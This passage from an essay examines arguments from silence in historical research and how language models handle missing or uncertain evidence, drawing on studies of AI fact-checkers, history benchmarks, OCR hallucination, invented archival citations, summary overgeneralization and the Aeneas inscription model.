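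The strength of the conclusion depends on the first three premises, and each can be more or less probable. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains a way to calculate it that the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed. One multiplies the probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps went well:

p = P(recorded) × P(survived) × P(found)

The result, *p*, is the chance that a real lawsuit would have left a record we could find. Now imagine 200 men like Webb, of whom creditors sued 100, so that the odds are even before anyone looks. If *p* is 0.36, a search finds records for 36 of the 100 and nothing for the other 64. It also finds nothing for the 100 whom nobody sued. Of the 164 men without a record, 64 were sued, or 39%. In general, starting from even odds:

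P(event | silence) = (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)

The table applies this to three invented states of the court's papers.

| Papers | Recorded | Survived | Found | *p* | Probability of a lawsuit after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clerk, damaged papers, no index | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Careful clerk, complete and indexed volumes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The same volumes, but only a tenth of them online, and a search that covers only the internet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

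Finding no mention of a lawsuit in complete papers nearly rules one out, but in damaged papers it lowers the probability only from 0.50 to 0.39, although none of the three premises looked especially weak. The last row could describe a chatbot that searches the web and reports finding no lawsuit. That report would be accurate but should barely change anyone's mind, even though a historian in the archive could find out in an afternoon.

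A missing record also supports a conclusion only about the event that would have been recorded. If a court's papers are complete and contain no suit against Webb, they show that nobody sued him there, but he could still have owed money to a brother-in-law who chose not to sue.

The main difficulty is finding the numbers. The philosopher John Lange, whom Milstead quotes, pointed out in 1966 that a historical event may be the only one of its kind, so historians may have no frequency to measure and must rely on hunches. Milstead suggests using the highest and lowest values that a reasonable person could accept. Sometimes historians can do better. Magness notes that if a document doesn't mention a well-known event of its time, they can infer something about how likely its author was to record such events. If other papers prove that creditors brought 20 lawsuits in the 1660s, and the court's volumes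 contain 18 of them, then 0.9 is a fair first estimate of the probability that a lawsuit was recorded and the record survived. This estimate may be somewhat high, because lawsuits that left traces elsewhere were probably the important ones.

People especially tend to overestimate the first premise. In *A Guide to Historical Method* (1946), which the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2024) quotes, the historian Gilbert Garraghan warns against assuming that news travelled in the past as it does now. Even people in high positions could remain unaware of major events for a long time. Augustine, one of the most learned bishops of his age, did not know of the Synod of Sardica, a church council.

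An author may also have known something and chosen to leave it out. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that silence often reflects a conflict between what people want their audience to believe and outside constraints on what they can say. A court clerk whose job was to record every lawsuit had little freedom to omit Webb's, but a diarist who was fond of Webb could easily have left it out. The diary's silence would therefore be weaker evidence that there was no lawsuit.

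### Silence at second hand

The premises are harder to satisfy when we must infer one writer's silence from another's. Milstead's main example comes from Walter Richard Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's works are lost, but the later church historian Eusebius described them without mentioning any reference to either Gospel. Cassels concluded that the two Gospels either did not exist in Papias's time or had no authority yet.

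As the theologian J. B. Lightfoot objected, this means inferring what Papias knew from what Eusebius failed to report about him. For evidence of the Gospels' authority to reach us, both men would have had to notice it and record it, and both records would have had to survive. So there are six probabilities to multiply instead of three. If all six are 0.95, silence lowers the probability that the Gospels already had authority from 0.50 to 0.21. If all six are 0.6, silence lowers it only to 0.49.

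A chatbot often relies on secondary sources without saying so. It may state that no source mentions a debt when it is drawing only on modern histories that cite no such source. A record of the debt could still exist. Historians may not have found it or thought it worth including, or the books that cite it may not be in the model's training data. "Neither of the two published histories cites a record of debt" is safer because it specifies which texts don't cite one.

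*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) offers a rival account of why arguments from silence succeed. It proposes that they are best understood through the perceived authority of the person making them and the audience's willingness to accept them. That may well describe how people come to believe these arguments, and it is a reason to worry about models that sound authoritative, but it doesn't help us decide whether a creditor sued Webb.

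### A rule that silence never refutes

Some AI systems avoid these judgements with a blanket rule. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model, GPT-4.1 nano, then checked claims from samples of the articles against Wikipedia and other websites, and labelled each claim supported, refuted or insufficient. For example, the claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives 1850, but insufficient if the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris. The prompt includes the rules that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence and that a claim the evidence doesn't mention is "NEVER" refuted.

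Saeed and Razniewski added the rule because a naive checker would treat every omission as a contradiction and report far too many errors. A program also enforces the rule by changing a claim's label from refuted to insufficient when the checker's explanation is that the evidence "does not mention" the claim. It changed the label for 2.3% of the claims first labelled refuted.

In McGrew's terms, the rule sets *p* to zero for every claim and every source. That is nearly right for a short web page about a minor politician, which leaves out most of the politician's life, but wrong for a source that is supposed to be complete. Suppose a model writes that a third John Webb left the town in 1670, and the register, which survives undamaged for that year, has no such entry. A historian would count the missing entry heavily against the claim, but the rule would label it "insufficient". Logic doesn't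 require such a blanket rule either. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some arguments from missing evidence are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of the claims in a sample of GPT-5 mini's articles and refuted 1.2%. The remaining 30.5% were rated "insufficient", meaning that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted them. Between articles one link from the starting subject and those six links away, the share of supported claims fell from 94% to 56%, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or below. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model was not stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the sources didn't cover them. That may be true of many claims, but few sources would contradict an invented detail about an obscure person, so most inventions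 would be rated "insufficient" too. The low share of refuted claims therefore can't show that inventions were rare.

A better instruction would tell the checker what each source is supposed to list. The checker would then treat a departure's absence from the register as evidence that it didn't happen, without doing the same for a motive, which the register isn't meant to record.

### Attested and inferred

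Some languages require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. Trouillot cites these markers, called evidentials, against the belief that only Western-educated people care about evidence. English has no such requirement, so the sentence "Webb left in 1664 because of his debts" can combine a documented year with an inferred motive without marking the difference.

An article on historical criticism at New Advent, a Catholic reference site, lists three indirect ways to learn about the past: negative argument (the argument from silence), conjecture and a priori argument. A historian who connects Webb with the Quaker families that left in the same year is making a conjecture, an explanation that would fit the known facts. One who attributes his departure to debt because most departing coopers were in debt is arguing a priori, from what usually happens. A reader can weigh these inferences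 only if the answer includes the facts behind them.

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell attested facts from inferred ones. It used the Seshat Global History Databank, which records what scholars know about more than 600 past societies. Each question asked about one feature of one society in a given period, such as whether it had writing (an invented example), and offered four labels.

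| Label | Meaning | Example for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Evidence shows the feature | Inscriptions survive |
| Inferred present | Direct evidence is missing or sparse, but indirect evidence points to the feature | No texts survive, but officials collected taxes over a wide area |
| Inferred absent | Direct evidence is missing or sparse, but indirect evidence points against the feature | Archaeologists have dug at few sites, and no neighbouring society had writing |
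| Absent | Evidence points to the feature's absence | Long excavation has found no texts, and visitors described a society that kept its accounts with knotted cords |

The last two labels often depend on an argument from silence, which is much stronger after a long excavation than after a short one.

The test drew on 36,000 data points, and Hauser and colleagues gave it to seven models in August 2024. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each of the four labels. A model that always answered "present" would therefore score 25%, the same as chance, although "present" was the right label 47% of the time. The scores ran from 33.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 46.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

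The distinction between attested and inferred doesn't seem to explain the models' low scores. When Hauser and colleagues used only "present" and "absent", the models scored between 57.6% and 63.2%, with chance at 50%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-4 Turbo got 28 with four labels and 20 with two. The models' basic knowledge of these societies was poor. They did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, and GPT-4 Turbo did better on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE (55.3%) than on the years after 1500 CE (38.7%). All seven models are long out of date, and the researchers told the Complexity Science Hub, where several of them work, that they planned to test newer ones.

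The test also has no label for "nobody knows". The databank records what is unknown or contested, but every question in the test requires a definite answer. A model could score 100% without having learned to say that the evidence is inconclusive.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models still have trouble with evidence. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's imperial officials for some 1,300 years, along with a checklist for marking each answer. On the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, Qwen3-235B scored highest of 18 models, with 28 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 14. The models did worst at integrating different viewpoints, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that they can't resolve conflicting records. GLM-4.6 met 23% of the criteria for this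 skill, and most models met 12% or fewer. The models also tended to reach conclusions without a complete chain of evidence.

The totals probably understate what the models know. The checklists average 27 items per question, mostly facts to include, so a short, correct answer loses many points. A prompt written for professional historical work doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 13 to 26. Gao and colleagues also discarded questions that were too contested for them to define stable criteria, and those are the questions where a model most needs to recognise the limits of its evidence.

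### When the evidence fits several accounts

Philosophers call a question underdetermined when the available evidence fits more than one answer about equally well, as it does for Webb's motive. Derek Turner argues that this happens often in sciences of the distant past, such as palaeontology, because time destroys traces and nobody can rerun the past as an experiment. Carol Cleland is more optimistic because a large event usually leaves many more traces than anyone needs to identify it, so researchers can reasonably hope to find a "smoking gun" that favours one explanation. Adrian Currie is also optimistic, and stresses that scientists can make up for missing traces with models, experiments and comparisons between cases.

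Turner once used the colour of dinosaurs as an example of something that scientists might never learn. More bones wouldn't have revealed it, but palaeontologists later recognised the remains of pigment structures in fossil feathers and worked out the colours of several species. They had learned to get a new kind of evidence from the same kinds of fossils. A model should therefore rarely say "We will never know", which is a prediction about future methods as well as a statement about the past. It can more easily defend a statement about existing evidence, such as "No known source gives a reason".

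Still, Cleland's optimism fits an asteroid impact better than a cooper's decision. The impact scattered debris around the world, whereas a private motive may leave one letter or nothing. If historians wait for a smoking gun, they may never write about people whom the archives barely mention.

### Critical fabulation

In 2008, the literary scholar Saidiya Hartman proposed another response, which she called critical fabulation. She wrote about "Venus", an emblematic figure of the enslaved woman in the Atlantic world, who appears in the archives of slavery without any record of her own words. Critical fabulation uses storytelling to imagine what might have happened to such people, and describes as fully as possible the conditions that put Venus in the records and kept her words out of them. According to *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025), the method does not present speculation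 as fact or permit a writer to invent a new historical reality.

Sui and colleagues propose a method called critical confabulation, which would use language models' tendency to fill gaps with plausible stories, normally a fault. A model would find gaps in a large archive and write several possible accounts of each, all consistent with the surviving evidence. Historians would then work with the results.

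A model might write one account in which Webb left to escape his creditors and another in which he followed the Quaker families. With each, it would list what comes from the register, what it inferred and what it made up. A historian could then check the first account against the creditors' papers and the second against the minutes of Quaker meetings elsewhere.

There is a serious case for having language models suggest several accounts of a poorly documented life, each labelled as a possibility. Historians who write only what documents prove write mostly about people whom officials and the wealthy chose to document. Historians can also imagine lives from fragments, but this takes close reading of huge collections, which limits how many people they can recover. Giving several labelled possibilities is also more honest than giving one confident guess, and it would correct a model's tendency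 to tell everyone who asks the same story.

There is modest evidence that language models can infer events missing from historical records. Sui and colleagues took a collection of Black writing and removed the documents that the open model OLMo 2 appeared to have seen in training. They chose 156 little-known people from the remaining documents and had OpenAI's o3 write a timeline for each, typically of six events. Then they hid one event at a time, gave a model the hidden event's date range and the other events, and asked it to describe the missing event in one sentence. A program counted the answer as correct if it was similar enough in meaning to the hidden event.

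GPT-5-chat did best, at 59.7%, when given a prompt that encouraged invention and a hint about the type of event. Most models scored below 50%. On average, the models were right about 44.8% of events that described a person's role and 24.9% of those about opinions and states of mind, a category that would include a motive such as Webb's.

The test differs from the proposal in two ways. It scored a single guess, so it doesn't show whether a model can write several distinct possibilities or whether the truth would be among them. It also hid only events that somebody had recorded, while the method is meant to recover events that nobody recorded or whose records were lost. Those events may be quite unlike the ones in surviving records. In the earlier example, where religious groups kept minutes and debtors burned their letters, a model could guess hidden events in the surviving papers very well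 and still be wrong about most of the people who left.

A related objection is that a model fills gaps with what is typical. If it has read about many coopers who left because of debt, it will tend to give Webb a debt as well. That might be a sensible guess, but critical fabulation exists to recover people whose lives don't fit the standard accounts. At least 15 of the 19 models also missed the same 38.5% of events, so asking several models for possibilities may produce less variety than it seems to.

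Consistency with the records isn't enough either. Trouillot grants that a theme park Disney planned, with exhibits on slavery, could have been as factually sound as the average history book, but in his view factual exactness was not the main issue. A story about Venus or Webb could likewise fit every document and still turn the person into entertainment.

The most practical objection is that a reader may copy an imagined account without its warning, and the next model may learn it as history, much as "vegetative electron microscopy" spread from paper to paper. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to track where each statement came from. It also needs a firm rule against made-up sources. Trouillot imagines publishing a story about a wartime massacre and supporting it with documents he had fabricated. "I have not written fiction, I have produced a fake," he writes. It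 can be honest to speculate about a conversation between Webb and his brother if the reader knows that a model imagined it, but not to cite an archive for a letter that doesn't exist.

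## Where models go beyond the archive

Inventing a letter is the most blatant way to go beyond the archive, but the uncertainties in a real document can also get lost before they reach the reader. Suppose damp has damaged the town register and only the first two characters of the cooper's surname are legible. The table shows his entry at each step as software and language models turn the page into an answer.

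| Step | Result | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Page | "John We…, cooper", under 1664 | The rest of the surname |
| Transcription | "John Webb, cooper, 1664" | The damage, and the chance that the name was West or Wells |
| Interpretation | Left for economic reasons | That the clerk gave no reason |
| Summary | "Craftsmen left because of debt" | Which craftsmen, how many, and whose inference this is |
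| Citation | "Webb to his brother, Town Archive, box 12" | That no such letter exists |

A model usually receives only the result of the previous step. If it summarizes a transcription that reads "John Webb", nothing in that text shows that half the name was a guess.

### A plausible word that is not on the page

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of a page into text. Traditional programs try to identify each character. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, write the transcription token by token, using both the image and learned patterns of which words usually follow one another. Those patterns help them read a faint word, but can also lead them to insert a word where nothing is legible.

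*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, July 2026) compared 17 transcription systems on 175 pages from a Uruguayan microfilm archive. Most of the archive's three million pages date from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, and investigators of human rights abuses rely on them. The standard measure, character error rate (CER), is the number of character changes, additions and deletions needed to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the correct text. On the median page, the best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, had an error rate of 1.72%, compared with 11.86% for Tesseract, a widely used traditional program.

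The researchers then read the transcriptions and found errors that barely affect the measure. Most of the vision-language models wrote plausible words for a patch of film with no recoverable text. Where a system accepted instructions, the researchers had prompted it to mark unreadable passages as illegible and not to invent missing text. Some models added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear. Others replaced one person or country with another, usually in legible text, so checking only the damaged parts of a page would miss many of these errors.

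A transcription's error rate doesn't show how easily a reader can notice the mistakes. If a model turns "Webb" into "Wood" on a page of 2,000 characters, it gets three characters wrong, an error rate of 0.15%. A traditional program that misreads 30 letters on the same page has an error rate ten times higher. But a reader who sees "Wcbb" will suspect a mistake, whereas "Wood" looks like a correct reading.

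Gardella and colleagues show that models can invent text and that an instruction doesn't reliably prevent it, but they don't report how often this happens. Because the archive is sensitive, they tested only models they could run on their own computers, so the study doesn't cover the leading commercial models. Different models wrote different words for the same unreadable patch, so comparing two transcriptions would expose some inventions. Whether the models' token probabilities would expose them too is an open question.

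Handwriting makes the problem harder. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, used a handwriting-recognition program and a language model to read fifteenth-century English court rolls written in heavily abbreviated Latin. The program made a first reading. The language model corrected it against the image, wrote out the abbreviations, and finally corrected the names and listed alternative readings. In four test cases, between 2% and 7% of the words differed from a printed scholarly edition.

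One of the four cases concerns the alleged abduction of fifteen-year-old Alice Shelley in the reign of Henry VII. The finished transcription gave the surname Elryngton as Baryngton. This was a reasonable guess, since capital E and capital B look alike in this handwriting, and Baryngton looks like an ordinary English surname. The transcription also placed the abduction at Kenyngton at noon, where the edition has Hunnesdon at ten in the morning. In another case, the transcription changed a dispute about one bullock to a dispute about "goods".

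Some of these differences may not be model errors. The printed edition of the abduction case is abridged, and Isom thinks the model's longer wording of a marriage date is probably closer to the manuscript. The last step also marks some uncertain readings by printing both names, as in "Brome [Grome]". But that helps only if the right name is on the list, and in one case it was missing. Someone who searches the finished text for Elryngton will find nothing and, because of a transcription error, may wrongly conclude that the name isn't in the record.

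Errors then pass into other systems. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers from digitized books about Visigothic Spain. Asked which king Witérico deposed, it replied "Liuva 11", because the OCR software had read the Roman numeral in "Liuva II" as an eleven. Having a language model clean up the text first brought no consistent improvement in the paper's comparison of 13 ways to extract text, and it often made accurate text worse. "Liuva 11" looks wrong, but if a model had changed it to "Liuva I", readers would have had no warning of the error.

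### Old texts and modern expectations

Even a faithful transcription needs interpreting, and systematic errors in interpretation can distort comparisons between periods. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (September 2026), Creanga and Dinu gave six language models 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German and dating from 1500 to 2000. The models rated the temperature of each month from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm). The researchers compared the ratings with an index that climate historians had compiled from documents. The table shows how far three of the models were from the index on average. Positive numbers mean the ratings were too warm.

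| Period | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.68 |
| 1700–1799 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| 1850–1899 | +0.60 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| 1900–1949 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| 1950–2000 | +0.81 | +0.21 | −0.52 |

The paper's subtitle, "LLMs Overestimate Historical Warmth", is true mainly of the later periods. Before 1800, all six models made the weather too cold. They all drifted from cold to warm, at rates ranging from 0.13 points per century for Claude to 0.34 for Gemini.

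The year explains only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors, so for a single quotation the drift hardly matters. It matters a great deal for averages, because random errors cancel out and a drift doesn't. Someone who averaged Gemini's ratings for each period would get a figure 0.33 too low for the sixteenth century and 1.01 too high for the early twentieth. The comparison would show 1.34 points of warming that isn't in the historians' index. (Part of this could come from the sample, which had equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months before 1900 but not afterwards.)

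Creanga and Dinu think the models apply modern expectations to old texts. To test this, they removed years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations and ran four of the models again. The drift barely changed, which they take as evidence that the models weren't inferring the date and adjusting for it. That inference seems weak to me, because the old spelling remained and a model could easily use it to distinguish a text of 1550 from one of 1950. Word meanings may also have changed, and Creanga and Dinu suggest checking whether "severe" described the same kind of frost in both centuries.

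A simpler problem is that the prompt required a number every time, so the models couldn't answer that a source didn't indicate the temperature, even when that was the right answer. A report of a flood, for example, may contain nothing about how warm the month was. Gemini rated one quotation about a flood in July 1983 at about −1, while the index puts that month at +3.

Tone is harder to judge than temperature. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) labelled 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books for six emotions and for irony, and had GPT-5.5 label the same paragraphs. Its emotion labels matched theirs 94% of the time on average, but high agreement is easy to reach because most paragraphs don't express most emotions. If 10 of the 200 paragraphs expressed a given emotion, a model that never found it would still agree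 95% of the time. On F1, a measure that also reflects missed cases and has a maximum of 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony.

Two of the disputed paragraphs show what went wrong. The first comes from a letter that the royalist Thomas Forde published in 1660. Forde wrote that the men who had wanted Charles I dead were now ready to engrave "Utinam viveres" ("If only you were living") on his statue. The Roman historian Suetonius says that opponents of Julius Caesar wrote those words on a statue of Brutus, who had driven out Rome's kings. Forde used a slogan against monarchy to mourn a monarch. GPT-5.5 labelled the paragraph angry and sad but not ironic.

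The second comes from a 1647 pamphlet by Matthew Hopkins, who hunted witches in the east of England. Hopkins sets out objections to his methods and answers each one. The paragraph begins at the end of one answer, where he boasts of convictions and claims that a witch sent the Devil in the form of a bear to kill him. It ends with the next objection, that poor people are being condemned for natural warts. GPT-5.5 labelled the whole paragraph sad, while the researchers found anger and fear. The sadness probably came from the objection, which Hopkins quotes in order to reject it. Much of this error arose because the researchers had split the books at line breaks before giving them to the model, which separated the objection from its answer and left little to show who was speaking.

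Johansen and colleagues admit that they can't prove their own labels are better. They also interpreted the two paragraphs with the help of the full books and modern scholarship, which GPT-5.5 didn't have. This makes the comparison an unfair test of the model's ability, but it does reflect how researchers use such models when they have thousands of paragraphs to label.

Their remedy is for a historian to label a random sample by hand, measure the model's average error on that sample, and subtract that error from the model's average for the whole collection. If a model finds anger in 30% of 10,000 letters, and in a random 300 of them it finds anger 8 percentage points more often than the historian does, the corrected figure is 22%. A related method worked well on the incomes of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920. A program that guessed each person's sex from their first name was right 81% of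 the time, but its guesses put women's typical income at 49% of men's, when the true figure was 44%. Checking a random tenth of the taxpayers corrected the estimate to 44%.

The correction fixes the average but doesn't show which letters the model misread. Like calibration training, it also needs known answers, so it can't help determine Webb's motive.

### Summaries that lose the limits of a claim

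When a language model summarizes a study, it may leave out the words that limit a claim, such as who was studied, where and when. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for overgeneralization, for example turning a result about the patients in one trial into a result about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

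Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that the study covered 4,900 summaries, and that asking for accuracy made overgeneralizing about twice as likely as asking for a simple summary. This suggests that adding an instruction to the prompt may not solve the problem. The article also describes the models as five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. The underlying figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is a smaller difference than "five times more likely" suggests. If experts overgeneralized in 20% of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the models did so in about 55%.

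PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* notes that the study tried only a few prompts and used mostly medical research. It also notes that the human summaries were written for experts, and their writers may be more careful than people writing for the public. Claude models stayed closer to the originals than the others did. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in 2025, but all of them are now out of date, so we shouldn't assume that the trend has continued.

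Part of the problem is that models often copy the way scientists write. Scientists often state a finding about a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) study such sentences in *Generics in science communication*. Readers can differ on how many cases the same sentence covers.

Historians write such sentences too. A book might state that "of the nine craftsmen whose reasons for leaving are recorded, five were in debt". A summary that reads "craftsmen left the town because of debt" loses the number, the majority whose reasons nobody recorded, and the difference between being in debt and leaving because of it. It also contains no "probably" that a later reader could question. The studies of scientific papers don't show how often this happens with history books, but the mechanism isn't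 specific to medicine.

The historian Jan Burzlaff described a different kind of loss in the journal *Rethinking History* in 2025, after reading ChatGPT's summaries of Holocaust survivors' testimony. In one testimony, a mother cuts her own finger to give her dying child drops of blood, but ChatGPT's summary left this out. Every sentence in such a summary can be accurate, and a test for overgeneralizing would not detect the omission.

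A few examples can't show that ChatGPT chooses what to keep less well than a person would, since any short summary omits most of a testimony. But a model that favours what is typical will tend to keep what many testimonies share, such as deportation, hunger and liberation, and to drop details that only this witness reported. Those details are why many historians read the testimony at all. Someone who reads only the summary also can't see that anything is missing, as they could with a gap in a damaged page.

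### References to documents that do not exist

Readers can protect themselves against a bad summary by checking the source, provided that the source exists. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs some of the world's most used research archives, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* (Vergano, December 2025) gives two examples of sources that don't exist, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

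Archivists do much of the work of checking invented references. The Library of Virginia estimates that 15% of the reference questions it receives by email were generated by ChatGPT. Only some of those questions contain invented references, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots make them up. Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that for her staff it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published article should appear in a catalogue somewhere, but an archivist can rule out a unique letter only by finding no record of it, and that evidence is no stronger than the archive's catalogue.

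An invented reference can also mislead users about the archive. A user who asks for Webb's letter in box 12 and learns that nobody can find it may conclude that the archive has lost it or is hiding it. The ICRC explains that a missing reference doesn't mean it is withholding information, because the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented the reference.

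The notice also makes the stronger claim that generative AI tools always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists". This is sensible practical advice for someone holding a suspicious catalogue number, but it is literally false, because a model can generate a sentence such as "No surviving source gives a reason". It is harder to determine whether models do so when the evidence is missing and give an answer when it exists.

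### Abstention on names from the Mongol world

The closest test so far is in Chen and Zhang's *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026). Their benchmark, MHER, published in August 2026, contains pairs of names from sources on the Mongol world, and the task is to decide whether both names refer to the same person. Names are a poor guide because one ruler can appear in several scripts under forms that hardly resemble one another, and two people were both called Oghul Qaimish, just as the town register could list two men called John Webb.

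Chen and Zhang gave five models 108 pairs of names, half of which referred to the same person. For each pair, a model divided 100% between "same", "different" and "ambiguous". The highest figure counted as its answer, and "ambiguous" counted as abstention. The models first saw the names alone, then saw them with a short description of each person drawn from a source for that name. The descriptions covered matters such as dates, family and office, without revealing whether the two people were the same. In a further test, Chen and Zhang attached descriptions of the wrong people and told the models that they had done so. They repeated this with three different mix-ups.

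| Model | Abstained: names alone | Right: names alone | Right: with evidence | Abstained: wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 32% | 100% | 81–85% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 6% | 99% | 78–88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 5% | 99% | 93–96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 20% | 100% | 3–6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 75% | 88% | 0% |

The four commercial models score poorly in the second column only because abstentions count as wrong answers. Between them, they gave 72 definite answers from names alone, and 69 were right. With evidence, they almost never abstained. Their abstentions on names alone contradict the ICRC's claim that such tools always produce an answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fits the claim much better, since it answered every time and was wrong about a quarter of the pairs.

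Five of the pairs were two different people with identical names. With names alone, the five models got none of their 25 answers right. With evidence, they got 24 right and abstained once. But Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher with the descriptions alone (94%) than with the names added (88%). When it saw how similar the names were, it merged ten pairs that it had correctly kept apart. A model that treats a shared name as proof could merge the cooper and the schoolmaster in the same way, even when it has both entries.

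These results are easier to achieve than they look. Chen and Zhang included a pair only if they could find good evidence for both names, and they wrote the descriptions themselves. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can use sufficient evidence once a historian has found and condensed it. The prompt also offered "ambiguous" as one of three choices. People asking a chatbot about an ancestor don't offer that choice, and without it, a model trained on tests that reward guessing may behave differently.

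Historians know the answer to all 108 questions. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose "ambiguous", it was right that two names were not enough to settle the question, but it would have been wrong to tell a user that no evidence exists. Recognizing that a prompt contains too little information is a different skill from recognizing that the surviving sources do.

Chen and Zhang also included ten pairs that experts had left unresolved, which come closer to the second case. All five models chose "ambiguous" for all ten. But the instructions had stated that scholars had not securely settled these questions and that the models didn't have to choose between "same" and "different". These instructions seem to have mattered a great deal, since Qwen3-8B abstained on all ten pairs but on none of the 316 in the full names-only test.

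GPT-5.6 Sol's result would mean little even without the hint, because a model that abstains on 95% of all pairs has about a 60% chance of abstaining on all of any given ten, whether or not experts have resolved them. A hint also doesn't always make a model abstain. Gemini 3.7 Flash was told in its instructions that the mismatched descriptions belonged to other people, but it still answered nearly every time and was right about half the time, no better than chance.

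Chen and Zhang also gave the models no historical evidence for the ten unresolved pairs. They left out the scholars' notes because these contained phrases that would have given away the right response. The models therefore never had to read the evidence on each side and find that it doesn't decide the matter, as a historian would. With the hint in the instructions and no evidence to weigh, the test can't show whether any of the five models would recognize an unresolved question unaided. Chen and Zhang acknowledge this, and describe the ten pairs as a check that the models can use the "ambiguous" option at all.

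They propose a stronger test that would give the models neutral evidence about unresolved cases, without a label. The test would also have to include resolved cases, because a model that always abstained would otherwise get a perfect score. Town registers would suit this test if some clerks had recorded why people left and others hadn't.

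## Archive tools that show what the evidence supports

A chatbot answers in sentences, which can easily leave out uncertainty. Tools built for historical sources can return other kinds of output, such as a range of possible dates or a list of documents to read.

### Aeneas and the *Res Gestae*

Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) introduces a model that restores Latin inscriptions and estimates where and when they were written. According to The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist*, its developers trained it on 176,861 inscriptions from three scholarly databases, about 5% of them with photographs.

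In Aeneas, one network processes the letters that survive on the stone, and three smaller networks use its output. One predicts missing letters, one predicts which of 62 Roman provinces the inscription came from (using the photograph if there is one), and one assigns probabilities to possible dates. Aeneas also converts each inscription into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its wording, date and place. It compares embeddings to find the most similar inscriptions in the collection. Historians call these parallels and can read them for themselves.

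When up to ten characters are missing, the right restoration is among the model's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time, or 58% when the gap's length is unknown. The model identifies the right province 72% of the time, and its dates are on average 13 years from the range that historians give. In a study with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions, the historians' dates were off by 31 years when they worked alone and by 14 with the model's help. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael et al., 2025) reports that the historians found the parallels a useful starting point in 90% of cases. Historians working with the model restored and placed texts better than either did alone, but the model alone was slightly better at dating them.

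The writer Jason Colavito told The Debrief that Aeneas did less well when he entered about two-thirds of a first-century inscription from Germany. He said it got the style and approximate date right, but its names and numbers were not even close. Such details, like the birthdays that chatbots invent, follow few patterns that a model could learn.

Aeneas's best-known test was dating the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. The model produced a small peak of probability at 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one at 10 to 20 CE. Google DeepMind reports that these match the two prevailing hypotheses about the text's date. Alison Cooley, a historian who worked on the study, says in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity* that Aeneas "hedged its bets" just as scholars do.

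### Are the two peaks new evidence?

The last sentence of the text seems to settle when Augustus wrote it, because he states there that he did so in his 76th year, which means between 23 September 13 CE and his death on 19 August 14. Ramage (1988), in *The Date of Augustus’ Res Gestae*, lists five other passages that point to the same period. Yet all but one of the scholars he reviewed preferred an earlier date, and they usually explained these passages as updates that someone else made after Augustus died. Kornemann, for example, eventually proposed seven stages of composition between 23 BCE and 14 CE.

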